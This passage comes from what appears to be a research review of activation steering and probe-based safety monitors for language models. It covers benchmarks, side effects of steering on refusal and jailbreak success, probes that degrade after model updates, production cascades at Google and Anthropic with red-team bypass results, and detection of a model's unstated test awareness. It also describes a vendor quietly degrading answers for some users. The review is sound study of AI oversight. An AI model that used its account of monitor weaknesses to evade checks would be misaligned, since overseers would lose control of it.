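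The choice of layer could also change the rankings. Yang and colleagues applied every single-layer method at layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the smaller model but 48% through the larger. In AxBench, difference in means scored 0.30 at layer 10 of the smaller model and 0.18 at layer 20. A-PSR had the advantage of acting at every layer. Its single-layer version raised the smaller model's overall score by 0.32, about a third as much as the all-layer version.

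The figures for full fine-tuning are the least certain. Because the method requires so much computation, both groups used it on only 20 concepts, and Wu and colleagues did so only for the smaller model. SteerScope's comparison across languages used 13 of those concepts for one model and 15 for the other. The training replies may also have made fine-tuning look worse. The instructions for writing them allowed text that was "not fully coherent" as long as the concept appeared, so a model that closely imitated them would drift off the user's question.

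The judge model adds more noise. In a check by Wu and colleagues, five people rated 30 answers each. GPT-4o-mini's scores correlated with theirs at 0.58, and the people's scores correlated with one another at 0.57. The judge is about as reliable as a single person on this task, which isn't very reliable. Averaging over thousands of answers removes much of the random error but none of the bias the scores share.

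The judge also doesn't check facts. Jin and colleagues present an answer explaining why stars are hard to see from a city, with FLAS steering it towards "numerical references or identifiers". The answer cites a US government agency for a count of 181,000 artificial lights and mentions $1,200 in damages, and both figures look invented. The judge gave this answer an overall score of 1.2 and gave 0 to the prompted answer, which explained light pollution without such figures.

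Neither benchmark tests conditional steering, which acts only when needed. SteerScope's 23 methods do not include LiSeCo or activation capping, and every AxBench prompt calls for the concept, so a gate could not improve results by turning steering off. Yang and colleagues also kept steering on while the models answered unrelated questions about mathematics or general knowledge. A well-designed gate would leave most of those answers unchanged, so SteerScope probably overstates the side effects a conditional method would have in use.

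Each concept test also consists of a single request, and the user doesn't try to talk the model out of the operator's instruction. In a long conversation, an instruction at the beginning can lose its influence, whereas steering acts on every new token. *DIAL* reports early signs that steering has an advantage over prompting in conversations with several turns. An operator who mainly worries about long or hostile conversations can't infer from these benchmarks that a prompt will be enough.

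## Stress tests: safety side effects, other languages and updated models

AxBench and SteerScope mostly test a method under the conditions it was designed for. But an operator builds a probe or steering vector once, and then the prompts, the users' languages and even the model's weights change. Such changes can make a method fail, as in an early case where Gemma, steered with LiSeCo's language probes, often failed to switch to Spanish on computer code. Stress tests keep the probe or vector fixed and change the conditions, or they measure properties that nobody meant to steer.

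### Effects that differ from one input to the next

A steering vector that works on average can still push the model away from the target behaviour on some inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked for such inputs in 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a model's personality or its attitudes to AI risk. They built a contrastive activation addition vector for each dataset and applied it to Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. At each strength, they subtracted the logit of the other answer from the logit of the target answer. They then fitted a straight line to the seven results and called its slope the steerability. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the target answer.

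Steerability varied widely within every dataset, and on several of them almost half of the questions had a negative slope. Suppose 55 of 100 questions have a slope of 2 and the other 45 a slope of −1. The average is 0.65, which looks like a modest success. Changing the steering strength can't fix this, because a stronger push moves the answers to the 45 questions further in the wrong direction, and a negative strength moves the answers to the other 55 in the wrong direction.

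Answer labels caused part of the variation. The models were easier to steer towards "A" on some datasets and towards "B" on others, even though the researchers had made each letter the target answer equally often, so balancing the examples doesn't remove this bias. The labels explained much of the variation on some datasets but left most of it unexplained on others. Datasets that were easier to steer on with one model tended to be easier with the other (rank correlation 0.77), so steerability seems to depend more on the examples than on the model.

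Tan and colleagues also added instructions to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that had worked well with the original prompts usually still worked, though less strongly on average. The rank correlation between the vectors' effectiveness under the original and changed prompts was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Vectors also tended to transfer better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts, although this relationship was weak. This is inconvenient for operators because they often want behaviour that the model doesn't normally show.

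### One fixed setting under changed prompts

An operator can't choose a new steering strength for every kind of prompt. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) therefore use separate calibration questions to pick one strength for each method, and keep it for all later tests. Each method then has to pass three gates.

| Gate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Control | The target answer has an average probability of at least 0.70, at least 0.15 more than without steering. Accuracy rises by at least 5 points, and the effect varies little between questions. |
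| Capability | Average accuracy on general tests falls by no more than 2 points. |
| Robustness | Under the worst change of prompt, the target answer keeps at least 80% of its earlier probability. |

The main comparison used questions about refusal to test two methods, contrastive activation addition and inference-time intervention, on four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. None of the eight combinations of method and model passed the control gate. On all four models, contrastive activation addition passed the capability gate and inference-time intervention failed it. Only contrastive activation addition on Gemma-7B passed the robustness gate.

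The robustness result is weaker evidence than it looks. In all eight cases, the worst change was Base64, an encoding that turns the question into a string of letters and digits. The target answer's probability then fell to between 0.46 and 0.51, about what guessing between two options would give. Models this small may be unable to read Base64, in which case the test shows little about steering. The ratio also favours methods that had little effect to begin with. On Llama-2-7B, contrastive activation addition fell from 0.77 to 0.51 and kept 66%. On Gemma-7B, it fell from 0.58 to 0.48 and passed because it kept 83%.

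Two milder changes, giving the model a role and relabelling the options from A and B to 1 and 2, did less harm. All eight combinations kept at least 92% of the target answer's probability under both. Steering against hallucination was more fragile, and inference-time intervention on Llama-2-7B fell from 0.83 to 0.68 under either change. Translating the questions into Chinese, or building the vector from 5% to 15% of the examples, could also weaken control.

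Some methods reduced the model's capabilities much more than others. On Llama-2-7B, contrastive activation addition lowered reading-comprehension accuracy by 0.25 points, inference-time intervention by 9.6 and steering along a principal component by 20.4. But Ding and colleagues chose each method's strength only for how well it controlled the output, so a weaker setting might have lowered accuracy less. They also did not run the same tests on prompting or fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether an instruction would have done better.

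### Side effects on other safety properties

A model's scores on general tests such as reading comprehension can stay the same while it becomes more biased or more inclined to flatter. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) measured such changes with 18 datasets covering nine areas, including refusal, bias, hallucination, social behaviour, moral judgement and reasoning. They applied five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to reduce hallucination, reduce bias or suppress refusals. Few operators would want to suppress refusals, but doing so tests how easily someone could undo a model's safety training.

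The benchmark measures side effects by what it calls entanglement:

$$\text{Entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\left(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\right)^2}$$

Here $y_d$ is the unsteered model's score on dataset $d$, and the sum covers the $n$ datasets outside the area that the vector targets. An entanglement of 10 points could mean that every score moved by 10, or that a quarter of the scores moved by 20 and the rest stayed the same. Squaring removes the sign, so the measure counts improvements as well as declines.

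Reasoning scores hardly moved, with entanglement below 2 points. Social behaviour and moral and political judgement changed most, with entanglement above 10 points on Llama and about 5 on the other two models. Social behaviours include flattery and efforts to prolong a conversation, and the worst decline in any one of them was 76%. Steering against hallucination also shifted the models' agreement with political statements, by between 25% to the right and 28% to the left. Llama moved right and Gemma moved left, so a test on one would have predicted the wrong direction for the other.

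The benefits of steering were often small compared with its side effects. Steering against bias closed less than 20% of the gap to a perfect score, yet it changed hallucination rates in Gemma and Qwen. Reducing one type of bias sometimes made another worse.

Siu and colleagues tried two ways to limit the side effects. The first was a filter that rejected any combination of layer and strength that changed the next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions by a KL divergence above 0.1. Without the filter, steering was more effective against refusal and hallucination, but entanglement often more than doubled. The second was conditional steering, which acted only if the prompt's activations resembled a stored example direction closely enough. For refusal, conditional steering was as effective as unfiltered steering, and its side effects were close to those of filtered steering.

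Conditional steering did worse on bias because the bias questions resembled the ordinary instructions used to calibrate the gate, and the gate opened too often. Conditionally steering Llama against one kind of hallucination also made it more biased and more likely to comply with harmful requests. A closed gate leaves the model unchanged, so the gate must have opened on prompts unrelated to hallucination. A better threshold might fix both problems if the gate's direction can separate prompts that should open the gate from those that shouldn't.

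Fine-tuning can have similar side effects. Siu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which fine-tuning on data unrelated to safety made models less safe, and training on human feedback made them more flattering. They did not fine-tune their own three models, so their results don't show which approach does more harm.

### Why steering one property moves another

A steering vector usually has components along directions other than the intended one. Suppose the first number in an activation tracks how self-aware a model sounds and the second tracks its tendency to refuse. Adding the vector $(3, -1)$ at a strength of 2 raises the first by 6, as intended, but also lowers the second by 2.

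Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, measured this overlap in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. To find a refusal direction $r$, they subtracted the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. They then used contrastive activation addition to steer the models towards traits such as sycophancy or openness, and measured the attack success rate, which is the share of 100 harmful requests that got an unsafe answer.

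When the researchers sent the harmful requests unmodified, steering typically changed the rate by less than 15 percentage points. When they combined the requests with simple jailbreak templates, the change ranged from a fall of 50 points to a rise of 57. The meaning of the trait did not always predict the effect. Steering towards sycophancy generally raised the rate, as one might expect, but steering towards coordination with other AI systems lowered it.

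A vector's overlap with $r$ predicted its effect much better. In the five larger models, the cosine similarity between a vector and $r$ explained at least 85% of the variation in the vectors' effects under one of the jailbreaks, but in the smallest model it explained only 2%. Vectors that pointed away from refusal made the model less safe. In the Qwen models, such a vector also reduced mistaken refusals of harmless requests, while one that pointed towards refusal increased them sharply.

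The same overlap changed the attack success rate more in larger models, which Li and colleagues interpret as greater sensitivity. Another explanation is that activations are larger in magnitude in some of these models. The vectors built from them would then be larger too, so the same strength setting would add a larger vector.

If overlap causes the harm, removing it should help. Subtracting the component along $r$, where $r$ has length 1, gives

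$$v' = v - (v \cdot r)\,r$$

In the example above, this leaves $(3, 0)$. In the experiments, however, removing the component typically reduced the change in attack success rate by only 15% to 25%. The reduction is evidence that the overlap has a causal effect, but the strong correlation made that one direction seem more important than it is. Refusal may depend on several directions, and later layers may also recreate the removed component.

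Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, got much better results by learning which direction to remove from the steering vector. They used gradient descent to search for a direction whose removal keeps the model likely to refuse harmful requests. The corrected vector must also produce nearly the same output as the original on prompts about the target trait, and it must not increase refusals of harmless requests. The table gives the average attack success rate in per cent.

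| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

The corrected vectors made the Qwen models safer than they were without steering, because the training objective rewards refusing harmful requests more often than the unsteered models do. The correction also worked against types of attack not used in training.

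Recalibrating the vector can therefore repair this side effect, but the operator has to train a correction for each vector, using a set of harmful prompts. Li and Kasneci tested only three traits, which they chose because models respond to them most reliably. The training constraints also protect only the target trait and the rate of mistaken refusals, so a corrected vector could still shift political views or increase flattery.

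### The Assistant Axis in 31 languages

Activation capping depends on a direction and a threshold, and Lu and colleagues took both from English conversations. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) rebuilt the Assistant Axis separately in 31 languages, mainly with Qwen3-32B. They used 30 roles and 50 questions, which GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, translated from English.

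The cosine similarity between the English axis and the axes for the other 30 languages ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with an average of 0.743. Sampling variation explains little of these differences, since two separate English runs gave axes with a similarity of 0.969, and two Swahili runs gave 0.886.

Similarity rose with a language's share of the pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web. It averaged 0.85 for languages with more than 1% of the pages, 0.78 for those with 0.1% to 1%, and 0.58 for the rest. Chinese was an exception, with a similarity of only 0.62 despite its large share. These are correlations, and the researchers could not test the cause because they had no access to Qwen's training data. The main trends also appeared in Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, though more weakly in Llama.

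To test how a cap set for English would affect other languages, Yoo and colleagues measured the model's average activation in each language when it answered as itself. They projected these averages onto the English axis at the eight layers that Lu and colleagues had capped, and compared them with the English thresholds. Only the English average was above the cap's threshold, with all 30 other languages below it. The English cap would therefore shift the model's typical activation in every other language, even when the model is already behaving as an assistant. The shift would tend to be largest in the languages with the least text on the web.

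This comparison covers only geometry. The researchers did not generate text with the cap on, so they can't say whether the cap would make answers in those languages worse, safer or barely different.

Setting a new threshold for each language, as they suggest, would stop the cap from acting on so many ordinary replies, but it wouldn't correct the direction of the push. The English and Spanish axes have a similarity of 0.911, so a push of length 1 along the English axis moves an activation 0.91 along the Spanish axis and 0.41 at right angles to it. The same push moves an activation only 0.38 along the Swahili axis and 0.93 at right angles to it. A new threshold may be enough for Spanish, but Swahili probably needs its own axis as well. That axis would be harder to build, because the model played its roles fully in only 38% of answers in the least-resourced languages, compared with 82% in the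 best-resourced ones. Nobody had checked the translations by hand either.

Yang and colleagues found that steering for the simpler concepts in SteerScope often kept its effect in other languages, but relevance and fluency fell further. None of the four languages they tested is among those with the least web text.

### Monitors after a model update

Operators may also change the model itself, by fine-tuning it for a new task or by quantising it, which means storing its weights with less precision to save memory. Either change can alter the activations, but the probe was fitted to the old ones. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested this by fitting linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B and then applying them, unchanged, after 12 kinds of update to the models. The probes were meant to detect harmful requests, high-stakes conversations and personal information,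 and to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them.

The tests covered 2,520 combinations of model, property, update, layer and training run. The next table shows how often the probes degraded. QLoRA trains a LoRA add-on for a model that has already been quantised.

| Update | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 43.3% | 13.8% |
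| LoRA, merged into the weights | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 53.8% | 13.8% |

It makes sense that quantisation and fine-tuning had different effects, because quantisation is meant to keep the model's calculations nearly the same, while fine-tuning is meant to change them. As expected, merging the add-on into the weights made no difference, since the model computes with the same numbers either way.

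Probes for some properties degraded much more often than probes for others. Over all updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 for 57% of the probes for personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high stakes and 8% for the test of safe and unsafe requests. The choice of updates probably accounts for part of the 57%, because some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal information from text.

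AUROC can also understate the damage. For harmful requests, the median drop in AUROC was only 0.024, but the median share of harmful requests that the probe detected at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 10 percentage points.

The percentages are less certain than the large number of combinations suggests, because they come from only two models and four properties. Duan also pooled the results from six layers, while an operator would choose a layer that works well. All the probes read only the last token, a design that did poorly in the high-stakes experiments by McKenzie and colleagues. Probes that pool over many tokens might hold up better or worse.

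Retesting every probe after every update takes work, so Duan trained a model to predict which probes would degrade. The predictor used only facts available beforehand, such as the type of update, the layer and the probe's original accuracy. When a family of updates was missing from the training data, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much the probes actually degraded, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. For a language model missing from the training data, the advantage was small, at 0.67 against 0.64. Such predictions can help an operator decide which probes to retest first, but they can't replace retesting.

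Fitting new probes to the updated model's activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, which suggests that fine-tuning had moved the information rather than erased it. Duan also tried a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through the old and new models and fits a matrix $A$ that maps each new activation $h'$ back to the old one. The original probe then takes $Ah'$ as input.

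Suppose an update rotates every activation by 90 degrees, so that $(2, 1)$ becomes $(-1, 2)$. A probe with weights $(1, 0)$ gave a sum of 2 before the update and gives −1 after it. If $A$ rotates the activation back, the sum is 2 again.

In a smaller set of 216 cases, 111 needed repair, and this method repaired all of them. Recovering half of the lost AUROC counted as a repair, which is a lenient standard, but typical results were much better. The probes for personal information scored 0.855 before the updates and between 0.853 and 0.861 after repair. The repair failed when Duan shuffled the pairs so that old and new activations came from different prompts, so it depends on matching the two models' activations for the same prompt.

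The operator needs the old model, or saved activations from it, to fit the matrix. The repair restores only what the probe could do before, so it can't help a probe that reacts to telltale words, or one that fails on conversations much longer than its training examples, as some probes in deployed systems have. Fixing those failures takes new training data or a different probe.

Duan tested only monitors, so we don't know whether the same mapping would repair a steering vector. A text-only judge needs no realignment after an update because it doesn't depend on the model's activations, but an operator should still retest it if the update changes how the model writes.

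## Evidence from deployed systems

Google and Anthropic both say they run probes on traffic to their commercial models. They describe problems that rarely come up in laboratory tests, such as prompts of a million tokens and harmful requests so rare that most alarms are false. Duan's tests suggest that a company that frequently updates its models must also keep retesting its probes.

### Misuse probes for Gemini

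*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations from a layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash while it processes the user's prompt, and they do not check the reply. Detection is hard because a request to attack a system can look much like a request to defend one, and both resemble ordinary programming questions, which are far more common.

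The researchers trained the probes on 3,175 examples, all but 41 of them single short prompts. They then tested the probes on other kinds of input, including conversations that turn malicious only after several turns and prompts filled with entire code repositories. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the long harmful prompts, the request for an attack came at the beginning, at the end or just before the last repository.

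Averaging scores over tokens fails on such prompts because harmless code makes up nearly all of the tokens. Suppose the request takes up 200 tokens that score 5 each, and every other token scores −1. The average is 2 in a prompt of 400 tokens, but −0.999 in a prompt of a million tokens, almost the same as for harmless code alone. Learned attention weights help only a little. Even if each of the request's tokens counted 150 times as much as any other, the request would get just 3% of the weight in the million-token prompt.

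The paper's MultiMax design replaces the average with a maximum:

$$f = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_j\,(v_h \cdot y_j)$$

Here $y_j$ is the activation of token $j$ after passing through a small neural network, and each of the $H$ heads has its own scoring vector $v_h$. Each head contributes only its highest token score, so extra harmless code can't lower the result.

Extra text can push the result up, however, because each token is another chance of a high score by accident. If each token had a one-in-a-million chance of setting off the alarm, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens would set it off 0.1% of the time and one of 900,000 tokens 59% of the time. As a compromise, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected computes attention-weighted averages within sliding windows of 10 tokens and takes the highest, so a single stray token usually matters less and distant text can't dilute the request.

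The table gives error rates in per cent. The security questions in the last column are harmless but resemble attacks.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Security questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 | 11.4 |
| Attention probe | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 | 10.1 |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4 | 7.8 | 30.5 | 4.7 |
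| Selected probe | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 | 6.7 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3 | 1.2 | 29.3 | 7.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 6.1 | 0.7 | 13.5 | 14.1 |

Training an attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but it made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory. The selected probe did nearly as well on long prompts without being trained on any. It was weaker on conversations with several turns, where it missed about twice as many attacks as Flash.

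Kramár and colleagues also combine all their tests into one weighted error, which was 2.64% for the selected probe and 2.04% for Flash. They write that a variant of the probe beat all the language models, but their results show an error of 2.50% for that variant, which is worse than Flash. The stated weights are 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on security questions, but the published totals fit a weight of 2 for missed attacks. With a weight of 5, the selected probe would score about 4.2% and Flash 3.1%. With either weight, the probe is somewhat less accurate than Flash on these tests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

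The researchers also tried about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. The search arrived at designs much like MultiMax, and the best one had a weighted error of 2.53%. The search scored designs partly on long prompts, so this result is weaker evidence that a probe can work on long prompts it wasn't built for.

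Determined adversaries can still get past all of these monitors.

### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

The probe does better when a language model handles the doubtful cases. In the Gemini cascade, the system accepts a prompt if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and flags it if the score is above an upper one. Flash classifies the prompts in between. To set the thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start by sending every prompt to Flash. They then reassign prompts to the probe from both ends of the score ranking, starting where each avoided Flash call adds the least error.

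The best cascade made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Flash still decides the cases where the probe is unsure, so the improvement must come from cases where the probe is confident and makes fewer serious mistakes than Flash. However, the margins of error overlap, and the researchers used the test data to choose the best point on the cost curve. The paper also gives the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. If every prompt cost the same to read, either share would put the cost below a tenth of using Flash on everything.

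A cascade matters even more for reducing false alarms. Suppose 100 of a million conversations are harmful, and a probe catches 90% of them with a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags about 10,090 conversations, of which only 90 are harmful. A second monitor then reads the flagged conversations and catches 95% of the harmful ones, also with a 1% false-positive rate.

| Stage | Harmful | Harmless | Harmful share |
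|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the probe | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Flagged by both monitors | 86 | 100 | 46% |

Blocking everything the probe flags would block about 10,000 innocent users to stop 90 harmful conversations. Adding the second monitor reduces the number of innocent users blocked to about 100, and this monitor, which needs more compute, reads only 1% of the traffic. Recall is slightly lower because the second monitor misses a few harmful conversations and never receives the 10 that the probe missed.

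The last row assumes that the two monitors err independently. They may not, since a question from a professional security tester could look malicious to both. If the second monitor wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless conversations that reached it, instead of 1%, about 1,000 false alarms would remain and only 8% of the alarms would be correct.

### Anthropic's production classifiers

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a cascade that Anthropic built to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It checks the reply as well as the prompt. A linear probe reads activations from all the model's layers at every token, and a running average smooths its scores. If the average passes a threshold, a classifier made by fine-tuning Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, reads the exchange. The final score combines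 both:

$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the combined score is −0.25, so the classifier's score can outweigh a moderate alarm from the probe. In the Gemini cascade, by contrast, Flash's output replaces the probe's score.

Combining a probe with a text classifier worked better in tests than using either alone, and better than combining two language-model classifiers. On a collection of jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with a classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores did with each other. This supports the idea that a probe and a text classifier make different mistakes, but it doesn't show that their mistakes are independent. Because the test used attacks, it provides little evidence about whether the two raise false alarms on the same harmless conversations.

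From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system as a shadow deployment, meaning it scored live conversations without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full cascade flagged 0.05%. The 0.05% covers all flagged queries, and the paper doesn't report how many were harmful. But Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, calls the trial a "deployment" and describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, 87% below the original system's 0.38%.

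The comparison with 0.38% also overstates the new system's contribution, because intermediate versions had already brought the rate down. The paper lists 0.073% for the previous generation and 0.036% for a cascade of two language-model classifiers, so adding the probe didn't give the lowest rate. The new system's clear advantage is that it needs only about an eighth of the computation that cascade needs, and a fortieth of what a single classifier reading everything needs. Anthropic puts the extra computation at roughly 1% of what running Claude Opus 4 takes, compared with 23.7% for the original system.

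Cunningham and colleagues also paid people to look for ways around the system. In about 198,000 attempts, the testers found one serious weakness, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Testers had found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the previous generation. At that rate, they would find an average of 3.7 in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The improvement is plausible, but one discovery is too little data to measure it well.

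Anthropic has since used probes against cyberattacks too. When it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the company was using probes to flag possible misuse in real time and could block traffic it identified as malicious. Anthropic acknowledged that this would cause friction for legitimate security researchers.

The acceptable number of false alarms depends partly on what happens after an alarm. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead when the cybersecurity classifiers flag a request. In a later post on these safeguards, Anthropic says it set a wider safety margin than for earlier models, blocking more harmless requests to miss fewer dangerous ones. Anthropic doesn't say in the post whether these classifiers include probes.

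### Monitoring without a predefined label

All these monitors look for something that their developers chose in advance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that needs no such label. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser $V$, turns an activation into a short text, and the other, the reconstructor $R$, turns that text back into an activation. Training makes the average of

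$$\|h - R(V(h))\|^2$$

as small as possible, where $h$ is the original activation. The trained systems accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. Nothing in this formula requires the text to be readable, so the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries and penalised the verbaliser for straying too far from that style.

Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The explanations mentioned the language well before the model wrote any of it, often before the prompt contained any plausible clue. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they later found such examples. This is strong evidence that the explanations were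 useful, because the training data confirmed them independently.

The auditors also looked for signs that the model represented a situation as a test without saying so in its text. They generated explanations for 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted a transcript if any explanation referred to a test. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), at least one explanation did so on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations.

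These percentages are useful only for comparison, because they depend on how many tokens the auditors sample. If each explanation had a 0.1% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, a transcript with 50 explanations would have about a 5% chance of being wrongly counted as showing test awareness. Sampling can also miss the relevant passage. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the method found signs of awareness less often than the model stated it openly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked that the measure responds as it should. It tended to fall when they made the test prompts more realistic. It also rose when they steered the model towards a direction associated with being tested, and fell when they steered the model away from it.

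The explanations often include false details, such as quotations that don't appear in the text. The researchers therefore rely on themes that recur over several tokens and look for other evidence before accepting them. The method also takes a lot of compute, since it generates hundreds of tokens about each activation. At 300 tokens per explanation, explaining every token of a 1,000-token reply would take 300,000 tokens. That may be practical for an audit, but not for checking every conversation.

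### Whether products use steering

Steering is much less well documented in products than monitoring. The audit of Opus 4.6 used steering for testing, but users never receive the steered text. In nine safety tests, auditors subtracted a vector for evaluation awareness at every layer, at several strengths, to check how the model behaves when it shows fewer signs of treating the situation as a test.

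The clearest evidence of steering in a product comes from the launch of Claude Fable 5. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's plan to make the model less helpful to people developing competing frontier models, without telling them, through methods such as changing the prompt, using steering vectors or fine-tuning a small number of parameters. Willison also quotes Anthropic as saying that it has "implemented" these measures. The company estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to jc-aiwiki, a digest of the system card.

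According to thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic withdrew the measures within 48 hours after heavy criticism, and now openly sends flagged requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic listed steering as one of several methods, which doesn't establish how many requests, if any, it steered. The measures were also meant to make answers less useful, so even a successful deployment would not have shown that steering can keep a product's text non-toxic or in character without making the text worse.

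### What the companies' own reports can't settle

The developers of these systems also wrote the accounts of how well the systems work. Kramár and colleagues call Google's deployment successful, but all their accuracy figures come from test prompts, and they report no results from live traffic. Anthropic reports figures from live traffic and had outside groups, including the UK's AI Security Institute, test various versions of its system, but the published results are the company's own.

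Even a company that wanted to publish every failure would struggle to count them, because a harmful conversation that the monitor misses raises no alarm. In the earlier example, the probe left about 990,000 conversations unflagged, 10 of which were harmful. Reviewers sampling these at random would have to read about 99,000, on average, to find one harmful conversation.

Measuring how much harm a monitor prevents would require a control group, such as similar users whose conversations aren't monitored. Neither company reports such a comparison, and leaving some users unmonitored would be hard to justify when the risk is that someone builds a weapon. A shadow deployment can't replace a control group, because it blocks nobody and so gives users no reason to change what they do.

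Companies may also keep failures and interventions to themselves. Users of Fable 5 learned about the hidden safeguards because Anthropic disclosed them. Another developer could steer its model without telling anyone, so the lack of published examples is weak evidence that steering is rare.

### Access to activations, delay and distributed serving

A monitor that reads activations has to run inside the system that serves the model. Storing the activations is often impractical. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per activation. At two bytes per number, a million-token prompt would produce 16 gigabytes of activations at one layer and 1.3 terabytes across all 80. Kramár and colleagues read a single layer, so they could save activations to disk and try many probe designs on them. They report that Anthropic's team, whose probe reads every layer, recommends recomputing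 the activations during training.

In use, a probe doesn't need to keep old activations at all. The running average in Anthropic's system requires one stored number. An attention probe seems to need the whole conversation, because each new token changes all the weights, but two running sums per head are enough:

$$N_t = N_{t-1} + e^{q \cdot y_t}\,(v \cdot y_t), \qquad D_t = D_{t-1} + e^{q \cdot y_t}$$

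Here $q$ and $v$ are the probe's weighting and scoring vectors. The head's score after token $t$ is $N_t / D_t$, so each new token takes the same amount of computation however long the text is.

The second stage of a cascade takes longer because a language model has to read the exchange. The service can delay the reply until the model finishes, or keep sending text and stop if the model judges the exchange harmful, though the user may already have read part of a harmful answer by then. This choice arises only for escalated conversations, about one in 18 at the rate Anthropic measured.

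Large models are also harder to monitor and steer because they don't fit on one processor. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, but each graphics processor used in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) has 48 gigabytes of memory. The usual solution, tensor parallelism, divides each layer's calculations among several processors. Standard research tools are often built for a single processor, and some rerun the model for every layer they examine.

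Desai and colleagues wrapped the layers of models with up to 70 billion parameters, spread over four processors, in software that can record or change activations during normal generation. Recording one kind of activation at all 80 layers for 1,500 tokens takes about 2 gigabytes. Steering requires no extra run of the model.

The paper reports steady shifts in the models' answers to multiple-choice questions and no loss of speed. Its best-known figure, a 41-fold speed-up, comes from comparing two ways of reading activations from an 8-billion-parameter model, so it doesn't measure how much steering slows a 70-billion-parameter one. The paper gives a speed of 21 tokens per second for the larger model, but the caption of the table with that number still contains a note to replace dummy values with measured results. The study is therefore better evidence of how to build such a system than of how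 much steering slows it down.

Conditional steering requires slightly more communication between processors than constant steering does. If each processor holds part of an activation, it can add its part of a fixed vector without waiting for the others. A gate or a cap depends on a weighted sum over the whole activation, so the processors have to exchange their partial sums before any of them can make the correction. Each processor shares only one number per direction, but the exchange is repeated at every steered layer for every token.
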